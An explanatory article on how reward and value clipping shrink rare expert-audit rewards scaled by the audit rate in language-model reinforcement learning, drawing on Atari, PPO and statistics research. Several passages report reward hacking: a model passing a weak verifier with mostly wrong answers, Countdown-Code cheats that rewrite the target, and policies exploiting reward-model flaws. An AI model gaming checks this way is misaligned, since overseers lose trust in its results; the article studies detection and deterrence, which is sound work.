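# Reward clipping and value clipping when rare expert audits are scaled up to stay correct on average

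## What is a spot-checked reward, and where does clipping act on it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, the scores often come from an automatic source, such as a set of unit tests or a second model that predicts human preferences, because a person able to judge the work properly has time for only a small part of it. With a spot-checked reward, an expert scores a random fraction of the outputs, and the training code multiplies those scores up so that the average reward comes out as if the expert had scored everything. Many training pipelines also clip, which means they replace any number beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. Clipping is meant to keep single extreme numbers from destabilising training, but it can also cut down the expert scores, because multiplying them up makes them extreme.

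### How a reward becomes an update

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which repeat a loop. The model (the *policy*) samples outputs for a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each output a *reward*, and an update shifts the model's parameters so that well-scored outputs become more likely and badly scored ones less likely. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the update as an average, over sampled outputs, of the reward times the direction in parameter space that raises the output's log-probability. An output with reward 8 therefore contributes eight times as much to the update as it would with reward 1, and an output with reward 0 contributes nothing.

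Using the raw reward as the multiplier makes updates noisy. If every output in a batch scores between 7 and 8, all of them get a strong push upward, even though only the small differences between their scores are informative. Training code therefore subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of the typical reward for the prompt, and uses the remainder, the *advantage*, as the multiplier. This doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1, so the unscaled pushes average to zero, and they still average to zero when multiplied by the same baseline.

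In PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method), the baseline comes from a *critic*, a network that predicts expected future reward. At each token the language model writes, the critic makes a prediction from the prompt and the text so far. Training fits these predictions to a *value target*, which is either the reward that followed or a blend of that reward with the critic's later predictions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

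### Why experts score only a few outputs

Good labels cost money or computing time. Chaudhari, Thomas and Zhang (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, start from the observation that large quantities of reward labels are often out of reach, above all when people supply them. The same limit can apply to machines. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, consider coding and arithmetic tasks where a stronger check, such as the full test suite, usually exists but costs too much to run on every sampled output. (In their own two environments the strong check was cheap, and they imposed the budget in order to study it.)

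Expert audits are needed because training on an automatic signal alone can reward wrong answers without revealing that they are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each output. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, the complete training record, including all the outputs, verdicts and gradients, has the same distribution whether or not any accepted answer is wrong. The feedback therefore can't show whether an accepted answer is correct. In their language-model experiment, the task was to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO on the verifier's reward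 alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct.

In an *audit*, an expert or strong checker scores one randomly chosen model output, supplying information that the easily obtained signal lacks. The *audit rate*, p, is the probability that a given output is audited, and the *expert score*, r, is the audit's score before any scaling. If an expert can read about 20 of every 2,000 outputs, p is about 0.01.

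### Dividing by the audit rate

Suppose the training code gives a reward of r to an audited output and 0 to the rest. If each output is audited with probability p, its average reward is p times r, which is too small by a factor of p. This only changes the unit of reward if every output has the same audit rate and audits are the only source of reward. It becomes an error when the reward is weighed against something that was not scaled down, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model, or when some outputs are audited at a higher rate than others.

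*Inverse-probability weighting* repairs the scale by dividing each audited quantity by its audit probability. The *scaled audit reward* is r/p for an audited output and 0 for an unaudited one. Its mean and variance over the random choice of audits take a line each:

Mean: p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r

Variance: p × (r/p)² + (1 − p) × 0² − r² = r²(1 − p)/p

The mean over the random choice of audits equals the score that an audit would have given, whatever that score is and however small p is. An estimate whose mean equals the true quantity is called *unbiased*.

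The idea comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, derived the estimator for population totals when units have different chances of being sampled. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, explain that each unit's weight is inversely proportional to its inclusion probability, which must be known and nonzero. An auditor may therefore check suspicious outputs more often, provided that the code divides each score by that output's own audit probability and that no output is exempt. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual interpretation of a sampled unit's weight as the number of units it represents, so at p = 0.01 one audited output represents a hundred.

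*Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of an online text, proves the general variance formula using a variable equal to 1 for sampled units and 0 for the others. The formula also has terms for pairs of units, but these are zero when the audits are independent, so each output contributes only r²(1 − p)/p. For a score of 1, the variance is 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation is therefore just under 10, while the mean is 1.

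Averaging over a batch of n outputs reduces the noise, because the variance of the mean falls as 1/n. If every output has score r, that variance is r²(1 − p)/(np), so at low audit rates and a given r it depends almost entirely on np, the *expected audits* per batch. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 256 outputs in one environment, with audit rates far above 1%. At p = 0.01, a batch of that size would contain 2.56 audits on average, and about 8% of batches would contain none.

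People accept this noise because the policy update, like the reward, stays correct on average. The raw policy gradient is linear in the rewards, and so is a group-mean baseline. Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed batch and with this baseline, inverse-probability weighting gives the same average gradient as auditing every output the initial check had accepted. The proof requires every step from reward to gradient to be linear, so it does not cover clipping, which is nonlinear.

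### A form that starts from a cheap reward

Paying 0 for every unaudited output throws away whatever the cheap signal does know. Where the pipeline has a *cheap reward*, w, for every output, it can pay w to all of them and use the audits only to correct it. An unaudited output receives w, and an audited one receives w + (r − w)/p. The mean is again the expert score:

p × [w + (r − w)/p] + (1 − p) × w = pw + (r − w) + w − pw = r

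The variance is (r − w)²(1 − p)/p. Setting w to 0 gives the plain scaled audit reward. The corrections and the noise are small when the cheap reward w is close to the expert's reward r, but an audit that finds a large error in w produces a large correction. With p = 0.01, an audited output receives 10.9 if w = 0.9 and r = 1, and −99 if w = 1 and r = 0.

Li and colleagues used this form in Countdown-Code, an environment where the model writes an arithmetic expression that should equal a target number but can cheat by rewriting the target in its own solution file. The routine test gives a reward of 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a well-formed failure. They wanted cheats to receive −0.8 on average, as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. They audited passing outputs with probability 0.28, so a cheat caught by an audit received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, while an uncaught one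 kept its 1.2. The average correction was therefore 2 points per cheat, applied as a drop of about 7 points to the cheats that were caught.

The audited reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a different structure. An unaudited output keeps its proxy reward. An audited output receives a stronger reward model's score, minus a penalty if the proxy reward exceeds that score by more than a tolerance. The average reward is therefore a mixture of the two rewards minus the average penalty, and the design does not aim to be unbiased for the stronger model's score. The penalty still scales with 1/p, because Wang and colleagues compare designs with the same expected penalty, which is p times its size. An audit at a 2% rate therefore carries ten times the penalty of an audit at 20%.

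### One output through the pipeline

Suppose an expert would score an output 0.8, the audit rate is 0.1, and the baseline is 0.7. The code replaces any value above the *clipping bound*, C, with C, and any value below −C with −C.

1. Score. The expert gives 0.8. A clip can sit here, on the expert score itself. If scores run from 0 to 1 anyway, a bound of 1 changes nothing.

2. Scale. The code divides by 0.1. The output now has reward 8 if the audit took place and 0 if it did not.

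3. Clip. This is the usual place for reward clipping, because the code normally clips whatever number arrives as "the reward", and that number already contains the division. With C = 10 the 8 goes through intact. In the form with a cheap reward, the clip can apply to the whole sum or only to the correction (r − w)/p.

4. Subtract the baseline. The advantage is 7.3 with an audit and −0.7 without. One time in ten 7.3 and nine times in ten −0.7 averages to 0.1, which is exactly 0.8 − 0.7. A clip can sit on the advantage as well. With a critic, the code also has to spread the advantage over the tokens. The reward normally arrives at the last token, and PPO passes it back to earlier ones with a weight that shrinks at each step, so the clip can act on one number per token.

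5. Update the policy. PPO limits how much the update can gain by changing a token's probability relative to its old value. That clip bounds the policy's movement and leaves the advantage its full size. Most training code also clips the gradient, scaling down the step for the entire batch when the gradient is too long.

6. Update the critic. Without an earlier clip, the value target is built from 8 or from 0. A critic that minimises squared error drifts toward the average of its targets, here 0.8. One possible clip acts on the target, replacing it with the bound when it is too large. Another, *value clipping*, limits how far the critic's prediction may usefully move from its old value in one update round.

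The phrase "clipping rewards to 1" can describe a bound applied either before or after the division by p. With p = 0.01, an audited expert score of 1 becomes 100 if the bound is applied before the division, but 1 if it is applied after.

Some operations limit the size of advantages without being called clipping. GRPO commonly divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, and Li and colleagues show that the result cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K in a group of K outputs. For example, if seven of eight Countdown-Code outputs receive the pass reward of 1.2 and the eighth, a caught cheat, receives −5.94, the cheat's advantage is −6.25 before the division and −2.47 after it. The normalised advantage would also be −2.47 if the cheat received the unscaled −0.8. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimisers (which rescale each parameter's step according to its recent gradients) act later.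 Li and colleagues note that both stop the average parameter step from matching the one a full audit would give, even when the average gradient is right.

Suppose the audit rate is 0.01 and the expert gives an output a score of 1. Dividing the score by the audit rate makes the reward 100. The reward clip in step 3, if set at 10, reduces this to 10, and the code then subtracts the baseline.

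## Why do reinforcement learning systems clip rewards?

Reward clipping, which cut a reward of 100 down to 10 in that example, comes from older systems that had no expert audits. Its best-known early users trained neural networks to play video games, and they clipped rewards because scores in different games were on very different scales.

### One learning rate for seven games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven Atari games from the screen's pixels. Their method, DQN (deep Q-network), predicts the total future reward for each possible action, counting later rewards for less, and mostly plays the action with the highest prediction. It uses these predictions in place of the policy-gradient loop. To train the network, the code computes a target for each remembered move by adding the reward that followed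 to the discounted best prediction for the next screen. It then shifts the network's prediction toward the target by an amount proportional to the gap between them.

The reward is the change in the game's score, so a game that awards points in hundreds produces much larger prediction errors, and much larger weight updates, than a game that awards points in ones. The learning rate scales every update, so if it is low enough to keep training stable on the first game, the agent hardly learns the second. Mnih and colleagues could have tuned a rate for each game, but they wanted a single design with a single set of settings to show that the method was general.

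"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" clipped rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zeros unchanged. According to the paper, this limits the size of the error derivatives and makes it easier to use one learning rate across games. The paper also acknowledges that the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Tested on the unmodified games, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven and a human expert on three.

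Replacing a reward with its sign isn't quite clipping, since it would raise a reward of 0.3 to 1, but the two give the same result on Atari because its scores are whole numbers. The better-known 2015 version of DQN clipped both the rewards and the difference between prediction and target to the range from −1 to 1.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why updates to the lower layers of a network grow faster than the targets it is trained to predict. To predict larger numbers, the last layer needs larger weights. The error signal passes back through those weights to reach the lower layers, so the size of the targets affects the lower layers' update twice, once through the error and once through the weights. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the update, and multiplying them by 100 multiplies it by 10,000. In training on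 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size varied from game to game by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it.

At an audit rate of 0.01, an expert score of 1 gives a target of 100 when audited and 0 otherwise, but the critic should settle near a prediction of 1. Its last-layer weights can therefore stay at an ordinary size, and the factor of 100 enters the lower layers' update only once, through the error. That update is still large, but it is rare, whereas a game with rewards in the hundreds causes large updates all the time.

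### Ghosts and pellets

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues give a pellet's value as 25. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so the agent has no reason to chase a ghost when a pellet is closer. In their experiments, the agent trained on clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets.

If nearly every nonzero reward in a game is at least 1 in size, clipping at 1 turns the sum of the rewards into a count of them, so the agent learns to score often, whatever each score is worth. van Hasselt and colleagues call this a good heuristic for Atari, where scoring often usually means scoring a lot, but they object that it relies on knowledge about Atari that may not hold elsewhere. Their more serious objection is that clipping changes the objective, so even a perfect learner would sometimes play differently than it would with unclipped rewards.

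### Rescaling without losing size

Their alternative, Pop-Art (short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), keeps the numbers manageable by rescaling them. The network learns to predict targets in normalised units, and the code converts those units back into points using a running mean, μ, and a running standard deviation, σ.

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and a target of 100 arrives. The running statistics move a fraction β = 0.01 of the way toward each new value.

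1. Update the statistics. The mean becomes 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. The running average of squared targets was 1, and becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99. The new variance is 100.99 − 1² = 99.99, so σ is about 10.

2. Correct the last layer. Without a correction, the new μ and σ would change the network's prediction for every input. The code therefore multiplies the last layer's weights by the old σ over the new one, here 0.1, and adjusts the constant term to match. A prediction of 0.5 becomes −0.05 in the new units, and converting back gives −0.05 × 10 + 1 = 0.5, as before.

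3. Learn in the new units. The target is now (100 − 1)/10 = 9.9, so the network trains on an error of 9.95 where the error in points is 99.5.

Updating the normalisation statistics before the network learns from a new target protects the network from a sudden large value. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the normalised target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the data. For β = 0.01, this limit is 9.95.

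Although Pop-Art bounds the normalized target, it keeps the target's size in σ. In the example, a first target of 1,000 would be normalized to about 9.95, barely above the 9.9 for a target of 100, but σ would be about 100 instead of 10. Multiplying the normalized target by σ and adding μ recovers the original target exactly. Clipping at 1 turns rewards of 25 and 1,600 into the same value, 1, and no later operation can separate them.

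They also prove that Pop-Art is equivalent to an algorithm that leaves the targets alone and divides the updates to all layers except the last by σ². The last layer still takes a step proportional to the unscaled error. This is useful for a spot-checked reward because, with the lower layers held fixed, the last layer's step is linear in the target, so its average over random audits is the step that full auditing would give. This isn't exactly true of the lower layers' steps, because a large target raises the σ that divides its own update.

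van Hasselt and colleagues also ran a small test with rare, very large targets. A network learned to convert binary codes into the numbers they represent, between 0 and 1,023. Once every thousand examples, the input was sixteen ones and the target was 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a small learning rate, which avoided damage from the spikes but left it learning almost nothing between them. Normalising the targets without the correction in step 2 allowed a rate ten times higher, but the error on ordinary numbers jumped after every spike. Pop-Art used the same higher rate and had much lower error overall. Its best β was about 0.32, a value at which no normalised target can exceed 1.47.

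Like audits, the spikes in this test were rare and huge, but each came with the same distinctive input, so a network could learn to predict them. A critic can't predict from an output whether a random audit will pick it. The test is therefore decent evidence that rescaling stops spikes from wrecking what a network has already learned, but little evidence about learning from spikes that arrive at random.

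### What happened game by game

For the Atari comparison, van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, a later refinement of DQN. One version clipped rewards and errors as usual, and another used Pop-Art instead of clipping either. With Pop-Art, the typical gradient size for 95% of the games fell between roughly 1 and 20, a far narrower range than with clipping. After 200 million frames of training per game, the raw scores for some of the 57 games were as follows.

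| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
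| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Pong rewards are never larger than 1 in size, so clipping doesn't change them, and agents score almost the same with or without it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts, and in Centipede its score improved ninefold. But in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor, it ended up scoring slightly below random play.

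The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. With scores rescaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median difference in its favour was 0.4%, close to a tie, while a few very large gains raised the mean difference to 34%. The comparison changed both the reward clip and the error clip, so these differences can't all be attributed to the reward clip.

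In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the true rewards did worse than one trained on clipped rewards. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a whole game. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which leads both agents to ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. With such a short horizon, an agent that sees the true size of the mothership reward will take it, even if it scores less in the long run. Clipping partly compensated for the short horizon by making the mothership worth no more to the agent than any other target.

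### Clipping sometimes wins

Three years later, some of the same researchers got a result less favourable to rescaling. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) built an agent with a policy and a critic, like PPO, and replaced its hand-tuned Atari tricks with learned substitutes, including Pop-Art. They then removed the substitutes one at a time. For rewards, they compared Pop-Art, clipping and raw rewards on 57 games, with eight training runs per game.

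This agent did very badly with raw rewards. Its gradient clipping and adaptive optimiser, RMSProp, weren't enough to cope with the range of scores. Pop-Art did far better than raw rewards, but reward clipping beat Pop-Art by a significant margin in aggregate. Reward clipping was the only one of the old tricks that clearly beat its learned replacement. Pop-Art did better on several individual games, including Centipede, where the agent trained on clipped rewards got stuck in a poor strategy.

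If clipping helped only by fixing the scale of rewards, Pop-Art should have matched it. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping also helps by changing the objective, since counting rewards is easier to learn than summing them and still leads to good play on many Atari games. They add that changing the distribution of rewards can affect exploration and risk preference, which they leave for later work. Their comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

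A smaller Pop-Art experiment used a chain of nine states and multiplied all the rewards by a constant. The ordinary agent got worse quickly as the constant moved away from 1 in either direction, while the Pop-Art agent kept performing well over several orders of magnitude. According to the paper, retuning the learning rate would work as well in a problem this small. Dividing by a single audit rate also multiplies every audited score by the same constant, which is easy to compensate for. The variance is harder to handle, because no learning rate removes it without also slowing the learning from everything else.

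They also ran both complete agents, one with all the old tricks and one with all the adaptive substitutes, on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning. The adaptive agent did much better. That result is almost no evidence about reward clipping, since rewards on those tasks already lie between 0 and 1.

Clipping and Pop-Art can also work together. DeepMind (2018) trained one agent on many Atari games at once. Scale differences hurt most in this setting because a game with large rewards can swamp the updates from the others. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was above the human median whether or not rewards were clipped. Without Pop-Art, the clipped agent scored much lower, and the unclipped agent never reached a meaningful level of play.

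### When the clipped values are mostly mistakes

Another reason to clip is that a learned reward can be wrong. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a policy and the network that produces its reward learn at the same time. In one task, the policy moves a small window over a cluttered image, and a second network predicts which digit the image contains. The policy's reward depends on the probability the second network gives to the right digit. Early in training, this network predicts poorly, so the rewards are noisy, the policy learns to look in the wrong places, and the network gets poor data to learn from.

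Their reward is the probability assigned to the correct answer minus the probability that a blind guess would give it. With ten equally likely digits, it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. They replace negative values with 0. They argue that a good observer who has looked at part of the image should rarely do worse than a blind guess, so a negative reward is probably an error by the second network.

The resulting reward gave faster and more stable training than the two alternatives on digit recognition and on a robot object-counting task. On a third task, where a policy learns 128 distinguishable behaviours, it performed nearly as well as a more complex method that trains an ensemble of networks. Li, Zhao and colleagues used three runs per setting. Most of the gain seems to come from using the plain probability instead of its logarithm, since they also clipped the logarithmic reward in the main comparison.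 They claim only that clipping on its own generally gave similar or better results.

Unlike the clip in DQN, this one sets a floor at zero without capping large rewards, and it is based on an argument about which values are wrong. It also introduces bias. Where the correct reward is 0 and the network's errors are as often positive as negative, the floor removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average reward comes out too high. Li, Zhao and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for less noise. The same trade is much harder to justify for a scaled audit reward, which is large only because of its weight and is probably the most reliable number in the batch.

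### From games to language models

Reward rescaling came into language-model training with PPO. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied which of PPO's many implementation details matter when the reward comes from human preferences. They had reason to suspect the details because Engstrom and colleagues had found, outside language models, that much of PPO's apparent improvement may come from small code changes that papers seldom discuss.

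One such detail is *reward scaling*, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of past rewards. It brings rewards to a common size without cutting any of them off. Another normalises the rewards and then clips the result:

clipped reward = clip((r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ)

Here r is the raw reward and δ is the bound, measured in standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues trace this operation back to Mnih's work on games.

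The rewards in these experiments came from a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one. Its training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 50 to every score would not affect it. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and subtracting their mean is sensible. Clipping addresses a different problem. When ordinary PPO ran for long enough, the policy found fixed patterns that earned abnormally high scores, and the distribution of rewards developed a long tail, but human readers and GPT-4 judged that the answers had not improved. In that setting, an extreme reward is more likely to come from a flaw in the reward model than from an excellent answer, and clipping limits how strongly training can push the policy toward the answer that earned it.

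Zheng and colleagues started from a model with 7 billion parameters and mostly used a random subset of their Chinese data. Reward scaling alone made no visible difference to training. Clipping the normalised rewards or advantages kept training steadier than plain PPO for a while. With δ = 0.3, training was stable only temporarily. Measures such as the distance from the original model were still climbing, which they took as a sign that the same collapse would come later. Runs with looser bounds moved the policy further and ended with higher reward-model scores, but Zheng and colleagues warn that higher scores did not mean better answers to human readers. They found it hard to pick the best bound in a limited number of trials, and they recommend a loose one together with other constraints on the policy.

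Zheng and colleagues settled on a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises and clips rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards. It also clips the critic's loss and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, which they found critical for long training runs. They tried clipping advantages as well, but found that a tight bound had effects similar to clipping rewards, and advised adjusting the reward instead.

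Zheng and colleagues did not use audits, but the following example applies their formula to audited rewards. Suppose an expert would score half the outputs 1 and the other half 0, and the audit rate is 0.01. An audited good output receives 100 and everything else receives 0, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 7.05. After normalisation, the audited good output has a reward of 14.1 and everything else has −0.07. Clipping with δ = 0.3 reduces the 14.1 to 0.3. Averaged over the random audits, a good output's normalised reward exceeds a bad one's by 0.142 before clipping and by 0.0037 after it, which is less than 3% of the original gap.

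PPO-max makes this worse because it adds the drift penalty after clipping the reward, so the penalty keeps its full size while the audit signal shrinks. Clipping does less damage under a loose bound, and in this example a δ of 15 would do none.

### Pass/fail rewards and old settings

PPO-max is one group's 2023 recommendation for handling rewards from a preference model. Many language-model pipelines now reward answers that an automatic check can mark as right or wrong, and the original reasons for clipping mostly don't apply to them. A reward of 0 or 1 has the same scale on every task and no extreme values to cut off, so a clip at 1 or above has no effect on training, much as clipping had no effect on Pong.

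Whether a library clips rewards by default can depend on the version a team runs, because maintainers can change defaults between releases. The effect of a bound also depends on where the code applies it. A bound of 10 on the raw reward has a different effect from a bound of 10 on the reward after dividing by a running standard deviation. Audits add another scaling step, since the audited reward is divided by the audit rate p to keep it correct on average. If the code clips the raw reward after that division, a bound of 10 that never affected a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0 starts to cut audited passes once the audit rate falls below 10%.

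## How much of a scaled audit reward does a fixed clip remove?

Take the plain form of the spot-checked reward, which pays r/p to an audited output and 0 to every other output, and suppose the code clips at C after the division. If |r|/p is no larger than C, the clip changes nothing and the mean is still r. If |r|/p is larger, the code replaces the reward with C or −C, whichever has the same sign as r. Since an audit happens with probability p, the mean becomes pC with that sign. One line covers both cases:

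Mean after clipping = sign(r) × min(|r|, pC)

Dividing by r gives the share of the audit signal that survives:

Share kept = min(1, pC/|r|)

The clip takes effect when the audit rate p is below |r|/C. Below that threshold, halving p halves the average reward. The shares for an expert score of 1 are as follows.

| Audit rate | Reward after division | Share kept, C = 1 | Share kept, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
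| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The bound of 1 matches the old Atari clipping range. When scores are 1, this clip removes the scaling completely, so an audited output gets 1 and the rest get 0.

The bound of 10 comes from PPO code. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues listed nine additions in the standard PPO implementation that the original paper left out or barely described. One of them clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. They had enough computing power to test only four of the nine in full, and they didn't measure the effect of reward clipping.

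Real audit rewards are large enough for some of these bounds to matter. Li and colleagues gave caught cheats a reward of −5.94. A bound of 10 would leave that penalty unchanged, but a bound of 5 on the whole reward would cut it to −5. Even at an audit rate of 28%, that would raise the average reward for cheating from −0.8 to about −0.54.

### The same loss in other fields

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old recommendation system to estimate how well a new one would do. Each logged reward gets a weight, w, equal to the new system's probability of making that recommendation divided by the old system's. These weights can be very large, so practitioners often cap them at a constant U. *Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the cap biases the estimate only through the records it clips, multiplying the expected reward of each by U/w. An audit weight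 is 1/p, so the share kept is pU, which matches the formula above for a score of 1. When rewards can't be negative, the bias is always downward.

Their remedy is to raise very small weights to a floor as well, so that overestimates on some records offset underestimates on others. This helped in their simulation, but it can't help here. Their floor is never above 1 and an audit weight is never below 1, so the floor never raises an audit weight.

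Collecting more data doesn't help either, because the formula doesn't include the number of outputs. At p = 0.01 and C = 10, a run with a hundred times as many outputs would give a more precise estimate, but it would still centre on 10% of the correct value. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same point about the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Clipping that penalty makes the training objective differ from the intended one, and the difference need not vanish however many prompts and outputs the training uses.

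### Clipping after rescaling

The table is for a clip applied directly to r/p. PPO code often also divides rewards by a running standard deviation, and clipping after that step removes less of the reward. Suppose every output would score 1 and the running standard deviation equals that of the reward per output, √((1 − p)/p). An audited reward is then 1/√(p(1 − p)) before clipping, which is 3.3 at p = 0.1, 10.05 at p = 0.01 and 31.6 at p = 0.001. A bound of 10 keeps all of the reward at p = 0.1, 99.5% at p = 0.01 and 32% at p = 0.001.

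But the result depends on how often the reward is nonzero, which depends on the share of good outputs as well as the audit rate. If half the outputs at p = 0.01 would score 0, the standard deviation drops to about 7, an audited good output has a reward of 14.2 after division by the standard deviation, and the bound keeps 70% of it. If nine in ten would score 0, the bound keeps 32%. The same setting therefore removes more of each audited good output's reward on hard tasks, where good outputs are rare, and less as the model improves.

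### Scores that end up identical

The examples so far used a score of 1, but expert scores usually vary, and the clip removes a larger share of larger scores. At p = 0.01 and C = 10, dividing by p turns scores of 0.2 and 1 into 20 and 100, and the clip reduces both to 10. Both end with a mean of 0.1. Likewise, scores of −0.2 and −1 both become −10.

Scores between −pC and pC keep their exact value on average, and scores outside that range average to pC or −pC. With pC at 0.1, the clip preserves the difference between scores of 0.05 and 0.08 but erases the difference between 0.3 and 0.9, so an expert's effort in telling the latter two apart is wasted. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the clip lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.095, which is 19% of the original. This is more than the 10% in the table because the clip removes a smaller share of lower scores. A score of 0.5, for example,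 keeps 20%.

Mnih and colleagues knowingly accepted this kind of loss on Atari, where the sign of a reward was still useful to the agent. For a language model, whether the sign is useful depends on the expert's scale. If the expert gives −1 for bad and 1 for good, the sign contains the whole verdict, and clipping only reduces the reward's size. On a scale from 1 to 5, every score is positive. At p = 0.01 the scaled scores run from 100 to 500, so every audited output is clipped to 10, whether the expert thought it excellent or terrible. The reward then shows only that an audit took place, and because audits are random, it contains no information about quality.

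Clipping the weight instead of the weighted reward, as Lichtenberg and colleagues do, preserves the relative sizes of the scores. With the weight capped at 10, scores of 0.2 and 1 become 2 and 10 when audited. Their means are 0.02 and 0.1, which are far too small but still in the ratio of one to five.

### When audit rates differ between outputs

Dividing each score by that output's own audit probability is supposed to make unequal audit rates harmless. A clip breaks the cancellation.

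Suppose two outputs both deserve a score of 1, and the code audits one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.01. Dividing each score by its audit probability gives rewards of 2 and 100 when audited, so both have a mean of 1. With C = 1, both rewards are clipped to 1 when audited, and the means fall to 0.5 and 0.01, a fifty-fold difference caused only by the audit rates. With C = 10, the first mean stays at 1 and the second falls to 0.1, which is still a tenfold difference.

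For scores of 1, a clip at C has the same effect as scaling the reward as if any audit rate below 1/C were 1/C. Medical statisticians often do the same when they weight patients by the inverse of an estimated probability of treatment, replacing any probability below a floor with the floor. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* gives 0.05 as an example, which caps the weight at 20, and describes the drawback as a bias that persists in large samples.

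A fixed clip removes the most from the cases with the smallest probabilities. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* simulated patient data in which some treatment histories were very rare. Truncating the extreme weights made the survival curves steadier across 1,000 simulated datasets, but it also shrank the contribution of rare, informative patients and changed the quantity under study. In an audited pipeline, the corresponding cases are the outputs that looked fine and so had a low audit rate. An audit that shows one of them is badly wrong is probably the expert's most useful finding, but clipping reduces its scaled reward the most.

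A clip also distorts comparisons between audit schemes. Suppose the audit rate times the fine is 1 in the design of Wang and colleagues, so the fine per unit over the tolerance is 50 at a 2% audit rate and 5 at 20%. An output one unit over the tolerance then loses 1 on average under either scheme. If we ignore the rest of the reward, a bound of 10 would cut the fine of 50 to 10 and leave the fine of 5 unchanged, so the average fines would become 0.2 and 1. Someone comparing the two schemes would conclude that rare audits deter less, partly because of the clip.

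The same thing happens when p changes during a run. If the expert's workload forces a team to drop p from 0.02 to 0.01 halfway through, the average reward halves under a binding clip, whereas without clipping it would stay the same.

### What the clip does to the noise

Clipping reduces noise, which is why people use it, but it can reduce the signal by the same factor. At p = 0.01 and r = 1, a clip at C = 10 lowers the standard deviation of the reward from 9.95 to 0.995 and the mean from 1 to 0.1.

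This holds at every bound when the score is constant. Call the audited reward v, whatever its size. The reward is v with probability p and 0 otherwise, so:

Mean: pv

Standard deviation: v√(p(1 − p))

Mean divided by standard deviation: √(p/(1 − p))

v cancels. The clip changes v from 100 to 10, and the ratio stays at about 0.1. Averaging over a batch of 2,000 outputs raises the ratio to about 4.5, again with or without the clip. To improve it, a team has to buy more audits.

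When audit scores are constant, a binding clip multiplies every audit reward by the same number below 1. If audits are the only source of reward, lowering the learning rate has much the same effect and is visible in the settings file. If the model also receives other rewards or penalties, the clip shrinks the audit rewards relative to those, which can change what the policy learns.

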